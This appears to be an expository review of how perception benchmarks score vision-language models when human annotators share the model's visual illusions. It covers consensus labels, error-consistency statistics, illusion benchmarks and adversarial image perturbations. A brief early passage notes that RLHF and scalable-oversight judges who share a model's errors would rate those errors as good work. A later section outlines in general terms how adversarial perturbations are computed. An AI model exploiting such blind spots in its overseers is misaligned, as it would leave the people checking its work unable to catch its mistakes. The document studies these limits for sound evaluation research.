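# Evaluating AI perception when human judges share the model's illusion

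## How a perception benchmark decides what is correct

A perception benchmark is a fixed set of images, each with a question and a stored answer, that researchers use to measure how well a machine sees. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the stored ones, which form the answer key. Many of the models now tested are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The stored answers usually come from annotators, who look at each image and write down what it shows or pick a label from a list. The validation set of ImageNet, probably the best-known test of this kind, has 50,000 photographs and 1,000 possible categories.

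Using human annotators' answers as the key works as long as the annotators see correctly. Visual illusions are the clearest case in which they don't. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an illusion as a mismatch between an image's physical properties and how people perceive it, and reviews evidence that some image classifiers trained only on ordinary photographs respond to illusions much as people do. When human judges and a model give the same wrong answer because of something in the image, they share an illusion, and the benchmark counts the model's mistake as a correct answer.

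Developers also rely on human judgement to train and supervise models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In either setting, human judges who make the same mistake as the system will see its mistake as good work.

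### Three answer keys

Two lines in a drawing can have the same length even though nearly everyone sees the upper one as longer. A benchmark could ask "Which line is longer?", a physical-fact question that can be answered by measuring, or "Which line looks longer?", an appearance question that only people can answer. Much of the confusion about whether a model answered correctly comes from asking one of these questions and scoring it with the answer key for the other.

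For questions of physical fact, the best answer key is measured truth, meaning an answer fixed without relying on how the image looks. It can come from how the image was made, from an instrument, or from later evidence such as a biopsy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), for example, distorts ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, with mosaics, stickers or bent vertical strips. The right answer for a distorted picture is the class of the original photograph. People assigned that class while looking at the clear photograph, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone recognising the object through the distortion.

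Most benchmarks rely on a consensus label, an answer taken as correct because most annotators gave it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, researchers collected about 50 human votes per image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) treats the most common vote as the truth when auditing the original labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls an aggregated answer like this a "silver label", as opposed to the "gold labels" that often come from experts, and criticizes annotation teams for treating agreement as proof of quality. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the measurement would give the same result. But annotators can agree because they all apply the same flawed assumption, so agreement does not establish validity, which is whether the measurement is correct. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled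 Perception System Development* (2025) separates accuracy from consistency, but quotes a practitioner who confuses them, saying of annotators that "their outputs should align to ensure accuracy".

The remaining kind of key is a record of what people see. It is the right key when the aim is to predict human perception, for example whether readers of a chart will take two shades of blue for the same category. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks to reproduce people's reports of illusions instead of the physical facts. A network that gave the true length of the lines would have failed at that task. Depending on the purpose of the score, the same human answers can serve as a consensus label, which is a proxy for the truth, or as a record of perception, which is itself the thing under study.

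*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) uses two kinds of question on the same pictures to test people and 12 VLMs. The pictures are computer renderings of objects that vary in shape, lighting and surface material, shown in pairs. The renderer's settings determine the answer to "Are these two objects made of the same material?" "Which one appears more glossy?" has no objective answer, since identical material can look shinier under a different lamp. On the material question, people were right 63.3% of the time and the best VLM, Gemma-4 with 31 billion parameters, 71.2%. Both were scored against the renderer's settings. If the answer key had instead been the participants' majority answers, a model would have lost a point for each pair that it got right and most people got wrong.

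### What a consensus label hides

The judge and the model can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. When both are wrong, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer.

| Majority of annotators | Model | Score against the consensus label | Score against measured truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correct |
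| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | Correct | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | Wrong | Wrong |

A consensus label gives the wrong score in two of these rows, but one error is much easier to detect than the other. *Theia* (2026) gives an example in which the model was right and the judges were wrong. VLMs describing photographs of disasters and accidents correctly described a bicycle accident that the annotators had missed, and the automated scoring counted the description as a false alarm. That is unfair to the model, but the error is detectable because the model's answer disagrees with the key, and anyone who checks the photograph can see why.

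Consistent disagreement between models and a benchmark's answer key is a fairly good sign of wrong labels. People have relabelled the ImageNet validation set twice. According to the more recent relabelling, done for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo collected the 1,892 images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. Among those with a decided annotation, 61% had a wrong label.

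Inspecting only the images where models disagree with the label can't detect a shared illusion. If the models make the same mistake as the annotators, they match the label and nobody inspects the image. Relabelling has a similar limit when the new annotators look at the same photographs and are prone to the same illusions. The 11.1% includes only errors that a second group of people could notice, so these data don't show how many labels are wrong in ways that would fool that group too.

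In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 images, the annotators' answers serve as the key. The annotators are right on 900 images and all report the same illusion on the other 100. A model that is right on every image scores 90%, while a model that is right on the 900 but shares the illusion on the 100 scores 100%. If the key came from measurement instead, the scores would be reversed. The usual quality check, annotator agreement, would not catch the error because the annotators agree on all 1,000 images.

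The ranking can be even less accurate. A model that shares the illusion and also fails on 5% of the ordinary images matches the key on 855 + 100 = 955 images. It scores 95.5%, well above the model that made no mistakes, although 145 of its answers are false. Hiring more annotators who share the illusion would not correct the key. Nor would statistical models that combine annotators' answers by weighing their disagreements, because these annotators don't disagree.

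Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, give the general rule behind this arithmetic. They showed 45 vision models 80 black silhouettes of objects and scored each model twice, once against the object's true class and once against the most common answer of ten human observers. The gap between the two scores depends only on images where the usual human answer is false:

accuracy − human agreement = (R − S) / n

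Here n is the number of images, R is the number that the model gets right and the typical person gets wrong, and S is the number on which the model repeats the typical person's mistake. In the made-up benchmark, the truthful model has R = 100 and S = 0, which accounts for the missing ten points, while the model that shares the illusion has R = 0 and S = 100. A model therefore lowers its agreement score when it correctly judges images that the typical person gets wrong. Athreya and Malladi want this property because they are asking whether a model can stand in for a human viewer of charts. In a benchmark that presents agreement as correctness, the same property penalizes a model for seeing better than the annotators. This situation is not rare, since 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the human observers on the silhouettes.

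### Measuring whether errors coincide

Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a model shares people's mistakes. Two observers who are each right on 80% of images may fail on the same fifth of them or on quite different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell these cases apart. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, to the record of which answers were right and which were wrong:

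κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement p_e is what two observers with the same accuracies would reach if their errors fell independently. With accuracies a and b, it is

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If both accuracies are 0.8 and the observed agreement is 0.84, then p_e = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. On 1,000 images this means 120 joint failures, compared with 40 if failures were independent. A κ of 0 means no overlap beyond chance, and 1 means failure on exactly the same images. When accuracies are equal, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as the proportion of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time,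 which is half in this example.

A person and a model can both fail on an image without sharing an illusion. If a question has sixteen options, the person may mistake a silhouette for a bear while the model mistakes it for a dog, and κ counts this as consistent error. A joint failure guarantees the same wrong answer only when the question has two options.

The calculation also needs a trustworthy answer key, because it starts from whether each answer is right or wrong. If the 1,000 images are scored against the consensus labels, each annotator has an accuracy of 100%. κ is then 0 between the annotators and the truthful model, and undefined (0 divided by 0) between the annotators and the model that shares their illusion. Against measured truth, the annotators and that second model each have an accuracy of 0.9 and fail on the same 100 images, so p_o = 1, p_e = 0.82 and κ = 1. Scoring against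 the consensus labels hides this complete overlap in errors because it counts the shared mistakes as correct answers.

High accuracy makes κ unreliable even when the answer key is perfect. Athreya and Malladi calculate that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of images, so κ depends on the remaining 9.5%, where a few images can change it substantially. Klein and colleagues prove that if one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does. They recommend tests on which accuracy is around 75% and not above 90%, with at least 1,000 trials per observer.

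Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can be. Suppose people are right on 80% of images, a strong model is right on 98%, and every one of the model's errors is also a human error. The observed agreement p_o is then 0.82, the agreement expected by chance p_e is 0.788, and κ is only about 0.15. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) likewise note that a model has to be roughly as inaccurate as people to reach the highest possible κ with them. When a model is very accurate, a low κ is therefore weak evidence that human checkers will catch its errors. The share of the model's errors that people also make is more relevant, and in this example it is 100%.

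With those cautions, the measurements so far suggest that the overlap is partial and varies with the model and the task.

- In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues found hardly any. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ between people and a standard network was 0.068, against 0.331 between one person and another.
- On the distorted photographs of Li and colleagues, where the best models match or beat the best human observers, κ ranges from 0 to 0.4.
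- For questions about photographs, *HumanVQA* (2026) puts the best models at about 0.4 with the human consensus.
- On the silhouettes, four commercial models were both more accurate than people and at least as consistent with them as the average pair of people, whose κ was 0.489. Eighty images is far below the recommended thousand, so the exact ranking of those models deserves little weight.

Part of the overlap between models' errors and people's comes from the information available in the image. Wolff and colleagues blurred a standard vision model's test images to remove fine detail, without changing the model. Its errors became more consistent with those of people who had seen the sharp images for a fifth of a second, with κ rising from 0.28 to 0.37.

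### A faint accent in a medical directory

Some annotation procedures depend entirely on the assumption that errors do not coincide. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes one for transcribing the *Guides Rosenwald*, French directories of doctors from 1887 to 1906. Two AI models from different companies read each page. Where they agree, the procedure accepts the text without human review, and where they differ, a person decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer sees only the entries on which the two results conflict. Yi justifies this by multiplying the models' error rates. If one model errs on 8.7% of fields and the other on 4.4%, and the errors are independent, fewer than one accepted field in 250 should be wrong.

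In a test on one page with about 380 fields, two errors got through every check. In one, the answer key gives a word as *Taibout*, split by a line-break hyphen. Three of the four models read *Taitbout*, a human checker agreed with that reading, and the word passed both layers without reaching the reviewer. Yi calls the word a surname and attributes the error to the hyphen. But the word appears where the address belongs, and Paris has a rue Taitbout. The models may therefore have filled in a familiar street name, and the key's reading is not obviously better.

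The other error was in the surname *Douvillé*, whose final accent is so faint that it looks like a speck on the paper. Llama and Grok both read *Douville*, so the person checking that pair saw no disagreement and the wrong form was accepted. In the other pair, Qwen also dropped the accent and Claude skipped the entry. The name reached the final reviewer only because the second checker had accidentally left the entry blank, which conflicted with *Douville*. The reviewer, who had also checked Llama and Grok, missed the accent again and accepted *Douville*.

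Yi calls this an irreducible failure of any method based on consensus, since poor print tends to lead every reader to the same answer. That seems slightly too strong for this page. Two annotators transcribed it by hand, without seeing any model's output, and the answer key they reconciled includes the accent. So at least one person could read the accent, and the failure was in relying on agreement to detect errors. Yi also built a larger benchmark from 105 sampled pages, keeping the 60 columns of print on which the models agreed well enough, and had people recheck one accepted field in each column. They found no errors, but zero out of 60 is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%, and they were looking at the same print. The directory came out every year, so a cleaner printing of the name in the 1888 volume could settle the accent when rechecking the 1887 page could not.

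## Classic visual illusions shown to vision-language models

The Müller-Lyer figure, which dates from 1889, consists of two lines of equal length with a pair of short fins at each end. The fins spread outwards on one line and fold back like arrowheads on the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. If that line is on top, the correct answer to the physical-fact question "Which line is longer?" is "equal", while the normal human answer to the appearance question "Which line looks longer?" is "the top one".

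A VLM that answers "the top one" is wrong in the first case but gives a good description in the second. Existing benchmarks differ in which of the two answers they store as correct.

### Which answer the benchmarks reward

In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first systematic tests of VLMs on illusions. They counted the human answer as correct because they were concerned with communication. In the checker-shadow illusion, a cylinder casts a shadow across a chequered board, and a square outside the shadow looks darker than one inside it, although both are the same grey in the image. Two people will agree on which one is "the darker square", but a machine that uses only pixel values can't tell which one they mean.

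In one task, each model received two images of the same pair of objects, one plain and one with surroundings that create the illusion. Answering "same" to the plain image and "different" to the other counted as human-like, and answering "same" to both counted as free of the illusion. A model that answered "different" to the plain image had failed the basic comparison, so that case counted as neither. Across 12 models, 15.6% of the results were human-like, 35.4% were free of the illusion, and the remaining half or so were failed comparisons. Larger models tended to be more human-like, but that trend rests on a few model sizes per family. Nobody outside the research team checked that the images fool people.

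HallusionBench and IllusionVQA, two benchmarks from 2024, instead score answers against physical facts, but these can be facts about the flat picture or about the scene it depicts. One IllusionVQA question asks which car is the largest in a picture of several cars at different distances, each covering the same area of the image. The stored answer is that they are all the same size. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) object in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* that this is true only of the flat picture. In the depicted scene, a distant car that fills as much of the view as a near one must be bigger, so "the farthest car" is also a correct answer.

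Motion illusions, which are still patterns that seem to drift or pulsate, raise a similar problem. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes the question "Is the image moving or pulsing?" The answer key follows the physical facts. People scored 100% on this category even though such patterns appear to move to most viewers, so they evidently answered from their knowledge that a picture on a page stays still. GPT-4-Turbo scored 87.95% on the same category without the images. Models that received the images scored anywhere from 4% to 96%, and some of the low scores may come from models that reported how the pattern looks. The motion questions don't measure eyesight, but they contribute to the gap on the whole benchmark between people, who scored 93.30%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 69.23%.

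In *IllusionBench+* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had annotators write the answer key for 1,051 images, more than half of them photographs of real scenes. In one, a man seems to drink from an enormous beer can that somebody else is holding close to the camera. In the key, "The man is drinking from the can" is false and "There is a visual illusion in the image" is true. The key therefore covers both what is in the scene and whether the picture misleads people.

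The second part is doubtful for 19 "trap" images, classic figures that an editor has physically changed. The key labels all of them as containing illusions. If the editor had lengthened the top line of a Müller-Lyer figure until it was plainly longer, a model that said there was no illusion would lose a point. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) treats that response as correct. GPT-4o got half of the true-or-false questions on the trap images right, while two human evaluators got all of theirs right. But the evaluators saw a proportional sample of 200 images, which would contain only about four traps.

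*Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2024) uses both pixel values and human perception as standards for correct answers, rather than choosing between them. Its dataset, RCID, has 19,000 realistic images, half of them with a colour illusion. Five participants judged each image, and the illusion half includes only images that deceived at least three of them, so the majority's answer on that half contradicts the pixel values. Each question has two versions, "based on pixel values" and "based on human perception", with separate answer keys.

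Before any training on illusions, the VLM LLaVA-1.5 hardly distinguished between questions about pixel values and questions about human perception. When the question about one type of illusion asked for pixel values, 35.4% of its answers matched the pixels and 41.2% matched human perception. When the question asked for human perception, the shares were 32.4% and 37.4%. The model's score depends slightly on which answer key a researcher uses, but the model did not do what the question asked in either case.

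Clear wording doesn't guarantee that people answer correctly. Shinozaki and colleagues showed 52 participants abstract drawings of classic illusions and asked separately about actual and apparent features. For the questions about actual features, they told participants to disregard how the figure looked. The most common answer was still the illusory one on six of the 16 drawings in the final set, mainly where the illusion concerned colour. A benchmark that used the most common answers as its key would therefore have had six wrong answers out of 16.

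### Three ways to arrive at the illusion answer

A VLM could output "the top one" for at least three reasons. Its image processing may make the top line register as longer, as human vision does. It may recall the famous figure, which appears on many web pages with its explanation, and repeat the answer it learnt there. Or it may have learnt how people describe such pictures, for instance that a line with outward fins looks longer, and apply that rule to the drawing it is given.

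A model that only recalls the figure should give the same answer to any picture that closely resembles the original, so researchers can test for recall by changing the picture. A model that has learnt the rule is harder to tell from one that sees as people do, because both change their answers when the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure change. The main designs differ in which of these explanations they can separate. The inducing elements in the table are the parts of a figure that cause the illusion, such as the fins.

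| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched control: no inducing elements | Effects of those elements from habits such as always answering "same" | Whether the elements change what the model sees or only remind it of a known illusion |
| Reversed version: inducing elements favour the other answer | Answers that follow the drawing from a fixed side or a memorised answer | Seeing from applying a learnt rule |
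| Lookalike: a familiar figure with a real difference | Comparing the objects from recalling that they are equal | Whether the model is subject to the illusion, since appearance and fact now agree |
| Separate "is" and "looks" questions | A false answer about the facts from a report of appearance | Where the report of appearance comes from |

### Lookalikes with a real difference

Ullman made versions of ten classic illusions that keep the general appearance but contain no illusion, and he calls these lookalikes "illusion-illusions". The arrows in his Müller-Lyer version have obviously different lengths, the grid that normally produces illusory grey spots has real ones, and an ordinary duck replaces the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. He also made simplified controls for nine of the ten.

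He showed these to eight models in late 2024 and scored each answer as human-like or not. For a real illusion, a model passed if it either reported the illusory appearance or explained that the figure was an illusion, so the score combines answers to two different questions. For a lookalike, it had to describe the figure accurately. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised most of the real illusions, but they also described most of the lookalikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion". They even treated some of the controls as illusions.

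People looking at two arrows of very different lengths do not report that they are equal, so these errors count against the idea that the models saw the original figures as people do. However, Ullman scored the free-text answers himself and assumed that people would judge the lookalikes correctly.

Shinozaki and colleagues supplied the missing human data and used fixed answer options. Their participants' majority answers were correct on every lookalike and every control. GPT-4o correctly answered both how the objects looked and how they actually were on 21 of 28 genuine illusions, a higher rate than the participants'. On the lookalikes of those 21, it answered both questions correctly only three times. In 17 cases it was right about how the objects looked but wrong about how they actually were. In the paper's example, it said that two circles of different sizes were the same size.

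The controls show that recall is only part of the explanation. With the inducing elements removed, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 11 of the 21, compared with three when the elements were present. The elements account for that difference, but the other ten errors must have another cause. Claude 3.5 failed on all 17 of its lookalikes and on 15 of the 17 controls. It tended to miss a real difference between two shapes whether or not the drawing resembled a famous illusion.

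In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded this comparison into a test called VI-Probe, with 27 illusions and 15 models. Every question was about physical fact. For each original illusion, they made "inverted" images at ten strengths, in which the objects really do differ. They also made controls for both the original and inverted images by removing the inducing elements. A model scored a point only if it correctly answered two opposite questions, such as whether the objects are the same and whether they are different.

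GPT-5 was right on 91.72% of the original illusions and 4.45% of the inverted ones. On the controls it went from 96.55% to 52.24%. Some of the fall therefore has nothing to do with illusions, since GPT-5 missed many real differences between plain shapes as well. To correct for this, Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy on the illusion images by the change on the controls, and call the result the illusion multiplier:

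R = |91.72 − 4.45| / |96.55 − 52.24| = 87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97

(The full formula adds 0.001 to the denominator to avoid division by zero, which makes no difference here.) GPT-5's accuracy fell about twice as far when the drawing contained the familiar elements. Sun and colleagues interpret values well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell by nearly equal amounts, 40.38 and 39.80 points, which gives an R of 1.01.

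R uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 5.14 points more accurate on inverted illusions than on the original ones, while its accuracy on the controls fell by 22.24 points. Its R of 0.23 would be the same if its accuracy on the illusions had fallen by 5.14 points. The four accuracies are more informative than R because they show the direction of each change.

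Another of their tests gives more direct evidence of recall. They removed the lines from the Müller-Lyer figure, left only the fins, and asked whether the two black lines were equal in length. GPT-5 consistently answered that they were, though nothing in the picture favored that answer. The final answer had to be yes or no, but the prompt also asked for written reasoning, which left room to point out that there were no lines.

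Human judges would not share GPT-5's errors on the inverted images. The inverted Müller-Lyer lines differ in length and look different, so a judge would notice the mistake at once. On the original figures, GPT-5 correctly answered "equal", where most people would report a difference. From those results alone, the model would seem to resist the illusion, but the inverted images show that it answers "equal" even when the lines differ.

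Sun and colleagues almost reversed the pattern for size illusions by adding a prompt that told the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge "exclusively on direct visual perception". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on inverted images but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals. Sun and colleagues describe this as an all-or-nothing switch from memory to vision, with a severe loss of accuracy.

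But the prompt also makes the question close to one about appearance. If asked how the figures look, people would say "different" for the original and inverted images, and "equal" for plain shapes of the same size. GPT-5's answers moved towards this pattern. It remained 100% correct on the controls with equal shapes, so it had not simply begun to say "different" every time. If the answer key recorded how the figures look to people, the fall from 98% to 14% would count largely as an improvement.

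### One drawing, eight instructions

Measuring how much depends on the wording requires asking both kinds of question about the same drawing. Watanabe (2026) did this in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, using two models Anthropic released that year, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. He tested each with "thinking" (reasoning before answering) off and on.

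He wrote a program to redraw 25 classic illusions with varied colours, sizes and positions, so that the exact images could not have been in any model's training data. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control, with four drawings of each, for a total of 300 images. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the outward fins move to the other line. For 11 illusions, two of the four control drawings contain a real 10% difference, to check that the models can detect one.

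Watanabe then asked about every image at eight levels of instruction:

- a false statement that favours one side, followed by a question about appearance
- a neutral question, such as "Which line looks longer?"
- the same question with a warning not to be fooled
- a physical-fact question, "Which line is actually longer?"
- a question about appearance after the information that the figure is an illusion
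- the same after naming the kind of illusion
- the same after giving the illusion's name
- the same after stating the truth: "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?"

With three wordings of each instruction and 16 repetitions, this came to 115,200 answers for each model and thinking setting, and 460,800 in all.

The raw share of illusion answers is hard to interpret. The words "Even so, which line looks longer?" invite the model to name a line, and a model that always prefers "top" would give the illusion answer on half the drawings by accident. For the 13 illusions in which the model chooses between two sides, Watanabe therefore ignores answers of "same" and calculates a direction measure:

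D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

Here n_ill is the number of answers that name the side the illusion favours, and n_other is the number that name the other side, across both normal and reversed drawings. Suppose a model names a side in 100 answers, 50 for each version. If it always says "top", it names the illusion's side in 50 answers and the other side in 50, so D is 0.5. If it switches sides with the fins and always names the side the illusion favours, D is 1. A D near 0 means that the model consistently chooses the opposite side from people.

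The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. Reversing the drawing doesn't change the expected answer, so the answers have to be compared with those on the controls. The stimulus effect Δ is the share of illusion answers on the normal and reversed drawings minus the share on the controls. If a model answers that the pattern seems to move for 95% of the normal and reversed drawings and 95% of the controls, Δ is 0.

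| Model | Illusion answers to the physical-fact question | Illusion answers on appearance, after the truth | D, after the truth | Illusions with an effect that depends on the drawing, after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

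The wording of the question made by far the largest difference. The models rarely gave the illusion answer when asked which line was actually longer, but usually gave it when asked which one looked longer. Naming the illusion or stating the truth in the prompt did not change their answers about appearance. Only the warning not to be fooled reduced illusion answers to that question. A benchmark that scored "looks" questions against measured truth would make Sonnet appear badly deceived, even though it gives almost no illusion answers to factual questions about the same drawings.

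D shows how much the illusion answers depend on the drawing. Haiku without thinking gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after being told the truth, but its D was 0.55, so the side it chose depended little on the inducing elements. Sonnet's choices followed the inducing elements on most figures. On the Müller-Lyer drawings, its D was 1.00 with thinking on or off, before and after it was told the truth.

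Recall explains the models' answers to four of the illusions better than sight does. For the Fraser spiral, the Kanizsa triangle and two patterns that seem to move (the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern), both models gave the illusion answer to at least 90% of the controls. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs at the corners make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. The control turns the notches outwards so that people no longer see the triangle, but the models still reported one, and Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion. Before the main run, Watanabe had checked summaries of the models' reasoning and found that the models named the illusion and its "typical" answer before replying.

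In the fifth case, the "rotating snakes", both models nearly always said that the control rotates, although people see no rotation in it. But when Sonnet with thinking named a direction of rotation for an illusion drawing, it named the predicted one 99% of the time. That direction depends on the order of light and dark segments, and Haiku chose the same direction regardless of the order. Sonnet seems to have recognised the figure and also used its details.

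The false statements also test whether the drawing matters. On illusion drawings, the prompt always claimed that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger, but the models still favoured the illusion's side, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. Sonnet usually agreed with such statements on the controls, so the drawing must have influenced its answers more than the claim did. The result is weaker evidence for Haiku without thinking. In 69% of its side answers on controls, Haiku named the side that the prompt had not mentioned, apparently because it took "even so" as a cue to disagree. Doing the same on the illusion drawings would lead it to name the illusion's side.

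Watanabe collected no human data and took the "illusion direction" for each drawing from the literature. But a published illusion may not work in a new drawing. Shinozaki and colleagues discarded their version of the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines should make one bar look longer, because only 28.9% of participants saw a difference. Sonnet's D on Watanabe's Ponzo drawings was about 0.5. Without human answers to the same drawings, it is unclear whether Sonnet did not share the illusion or the drawings do not produce it in people.

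The evidence also doesn't establish whether the models judge the physical facts of an illusion by comparing its parts or by remembering the answer. All the models except Haiku without thinking, which scored 77%, detected the real 10% differences almost perfectly, a clear advance on the models of 2024. But those differences occur only in the controls. Every normal and reversed drawing in which the model compares two lengths, sizes or shades contains an equal pair, so "same" is always correct. A model that recognised the figure and remembered that such pairs are equal would get these right without comparing anything, as GPT-5 appears to have done. Testing models on an inverted image of the kind Sun and colleagues used, with Watanabe's eight instructions, would distinguish comparison from recall.

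### Seeing the illusion or knowing about it

On appearance questions, Watanabe's results with the best model are evidence against pure recall for about two thirds of the figures. He acknowledges that they don't distinguish between the remaining explanations. For example, a model that has learnt that outward fins make a line look longer only needs to find the fins to answer, so its answer will change sides when the fins do.

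The model gives the same answer after being told that the lines are equal, but this is no more decisive. In people, it is good evidence of a perceptual effect, because they know that the lines are equal and still see a difference. A language model has read many explanations of the form "the lines are equal, but the top one looks longer". In the last instruction, Watanabe gives the model the first half of such a sentence and asks for the second, which the model could supply from text it has read.

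Vision models without language avoid this problem, since they can't have learned from text what people report. Mao and colleagues trained several image classifiers on 6,000 simple pictures without illusions to identify the darker of two rectangles or classify them as identical. The classifiers were right on more than 95% of new pictures of that kind but less accurate on pictures with a contrast illusion. This fits the evidence on image classifiers that Yang and colleagues reviewed. However, accuracy could also have fallen because the illusion pictures were harder or less familiar, so the errors count as a shared illusion only if they are in the same direction as human errors.

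The strength of an illusion is more revealing than its presence, because verbal descriptions seldom specify how strong the effect should be. Mao and colleagues varied the similarity between the foreground and background colours and, in another type of picture, the number of stripes. Both human participants and LLaVA made more errors when the colours were more similar or there were more stripes. This suggests that the effect arises in image processing, at least for these colour illusions. The comparison would be stronger if it included the size of the real difference that exactly cancels the illusion for people and for the model.

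On a benchmark that uses only famous figures, a model will score much the same whether it has learnt what people say about them or processes images similarly to people. The difference matters for pictures that nobody has written about. If a model has only learnt what people say about the Müller-Lyer figure, that alone is no reason to expect it to share human mistakes on an unfamiliar photograph. A model with visual processing similar to ours might share many mistakes that nobody has catalogued.

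In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) assembled 650 unedited photographs of misleading real scenes and recorded both the physical situation and the usual human misperception for each. Three annotators reported what they saw, and a photograph stayed in the set only if their impressions matched the recorded misperception. When answers were scored against the physical situation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 61.39% accurate and GPT-5.5 was 59.22% accurate. These scores don't show how many of the models' errors match the human misperception, but researchers can count them because the dataset records both.

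Training answers also affect which mistakes a model makes. When Mao and colleagues trained LLaVA on illusion images with answers that followed the pixel values, the model gave the physically correct answer on more than 90% of new contrast and stripe illusions. Training on human answers changed its behaviour less, so in this experiment the model did not fully acquire the annotators' illusion. The most useful approach was to train on both kinds of answer and specify in each question which kind to give. On contrast illusions, the model then gave the pixel answer 83.9% of the time when asked about pixels, and the human answer 79.0% of the time when asked about human perception. Human reports of an illusion therefore did little harm as training data when they were labelled as reports of appearance.

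## Altered images that mislead both classifiers and people

Researchers test whether classic illusions, which mislead people, also mislead models. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change to an image, usually a small one, that a program computes to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In a well-known example, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, while people still see a panda.

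To compute such a change, the program needs a network that assigns a probability to every class. It works out how the probability of the right class would respond if each colour value in the image went slightly up or down, moves every value in the direction that lowers that probability, and repeats. After each step it pulls back any value that has strayed too far from the original. In the most common test on CIFAR-10, the limit is 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound on a perturbation δ is

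max |δ_i| ≤ 8/255

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the program can adjust 3,072 numbers, each by about 3% of its range.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the bound leads to a wrong answer. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers estimate this share with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, and a stronger attack may later lower the estimate. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their AutoAttack results. One ordinary network in their comparison correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 0% under attack. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers also attack the training images and train the network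 to give the original labels.

An attacked image keeps the label of the original photograph as its correct answer. LAION-C follows the same rule for its distorted photographs, but those distortions only make an object harder to recognise, while an attack can push the picture towards a different class. If the bound on pixel changes were 255/255, the full range, an attack could replace a horse with a photograph of a dog, and nobody would call "dog" a mistake. The rule therefore depends on the assumption, which Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) state in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, that their small perturbations are "insufficient to change the true class". Where that assumption fails, the model loses a point for giving the same answer as people, which is the reverse of the scoring error that a consensus label produces.

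### What people see when the image changes

Elsayed and colleagues tested people under conditions that made mistakes likely. Their 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. In the main test, the perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 levels, four times the CIFAR-10 bound. The researchers computed each perturbation to mislead ten networks at once, because a change that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another observer. They also gave each network an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does.

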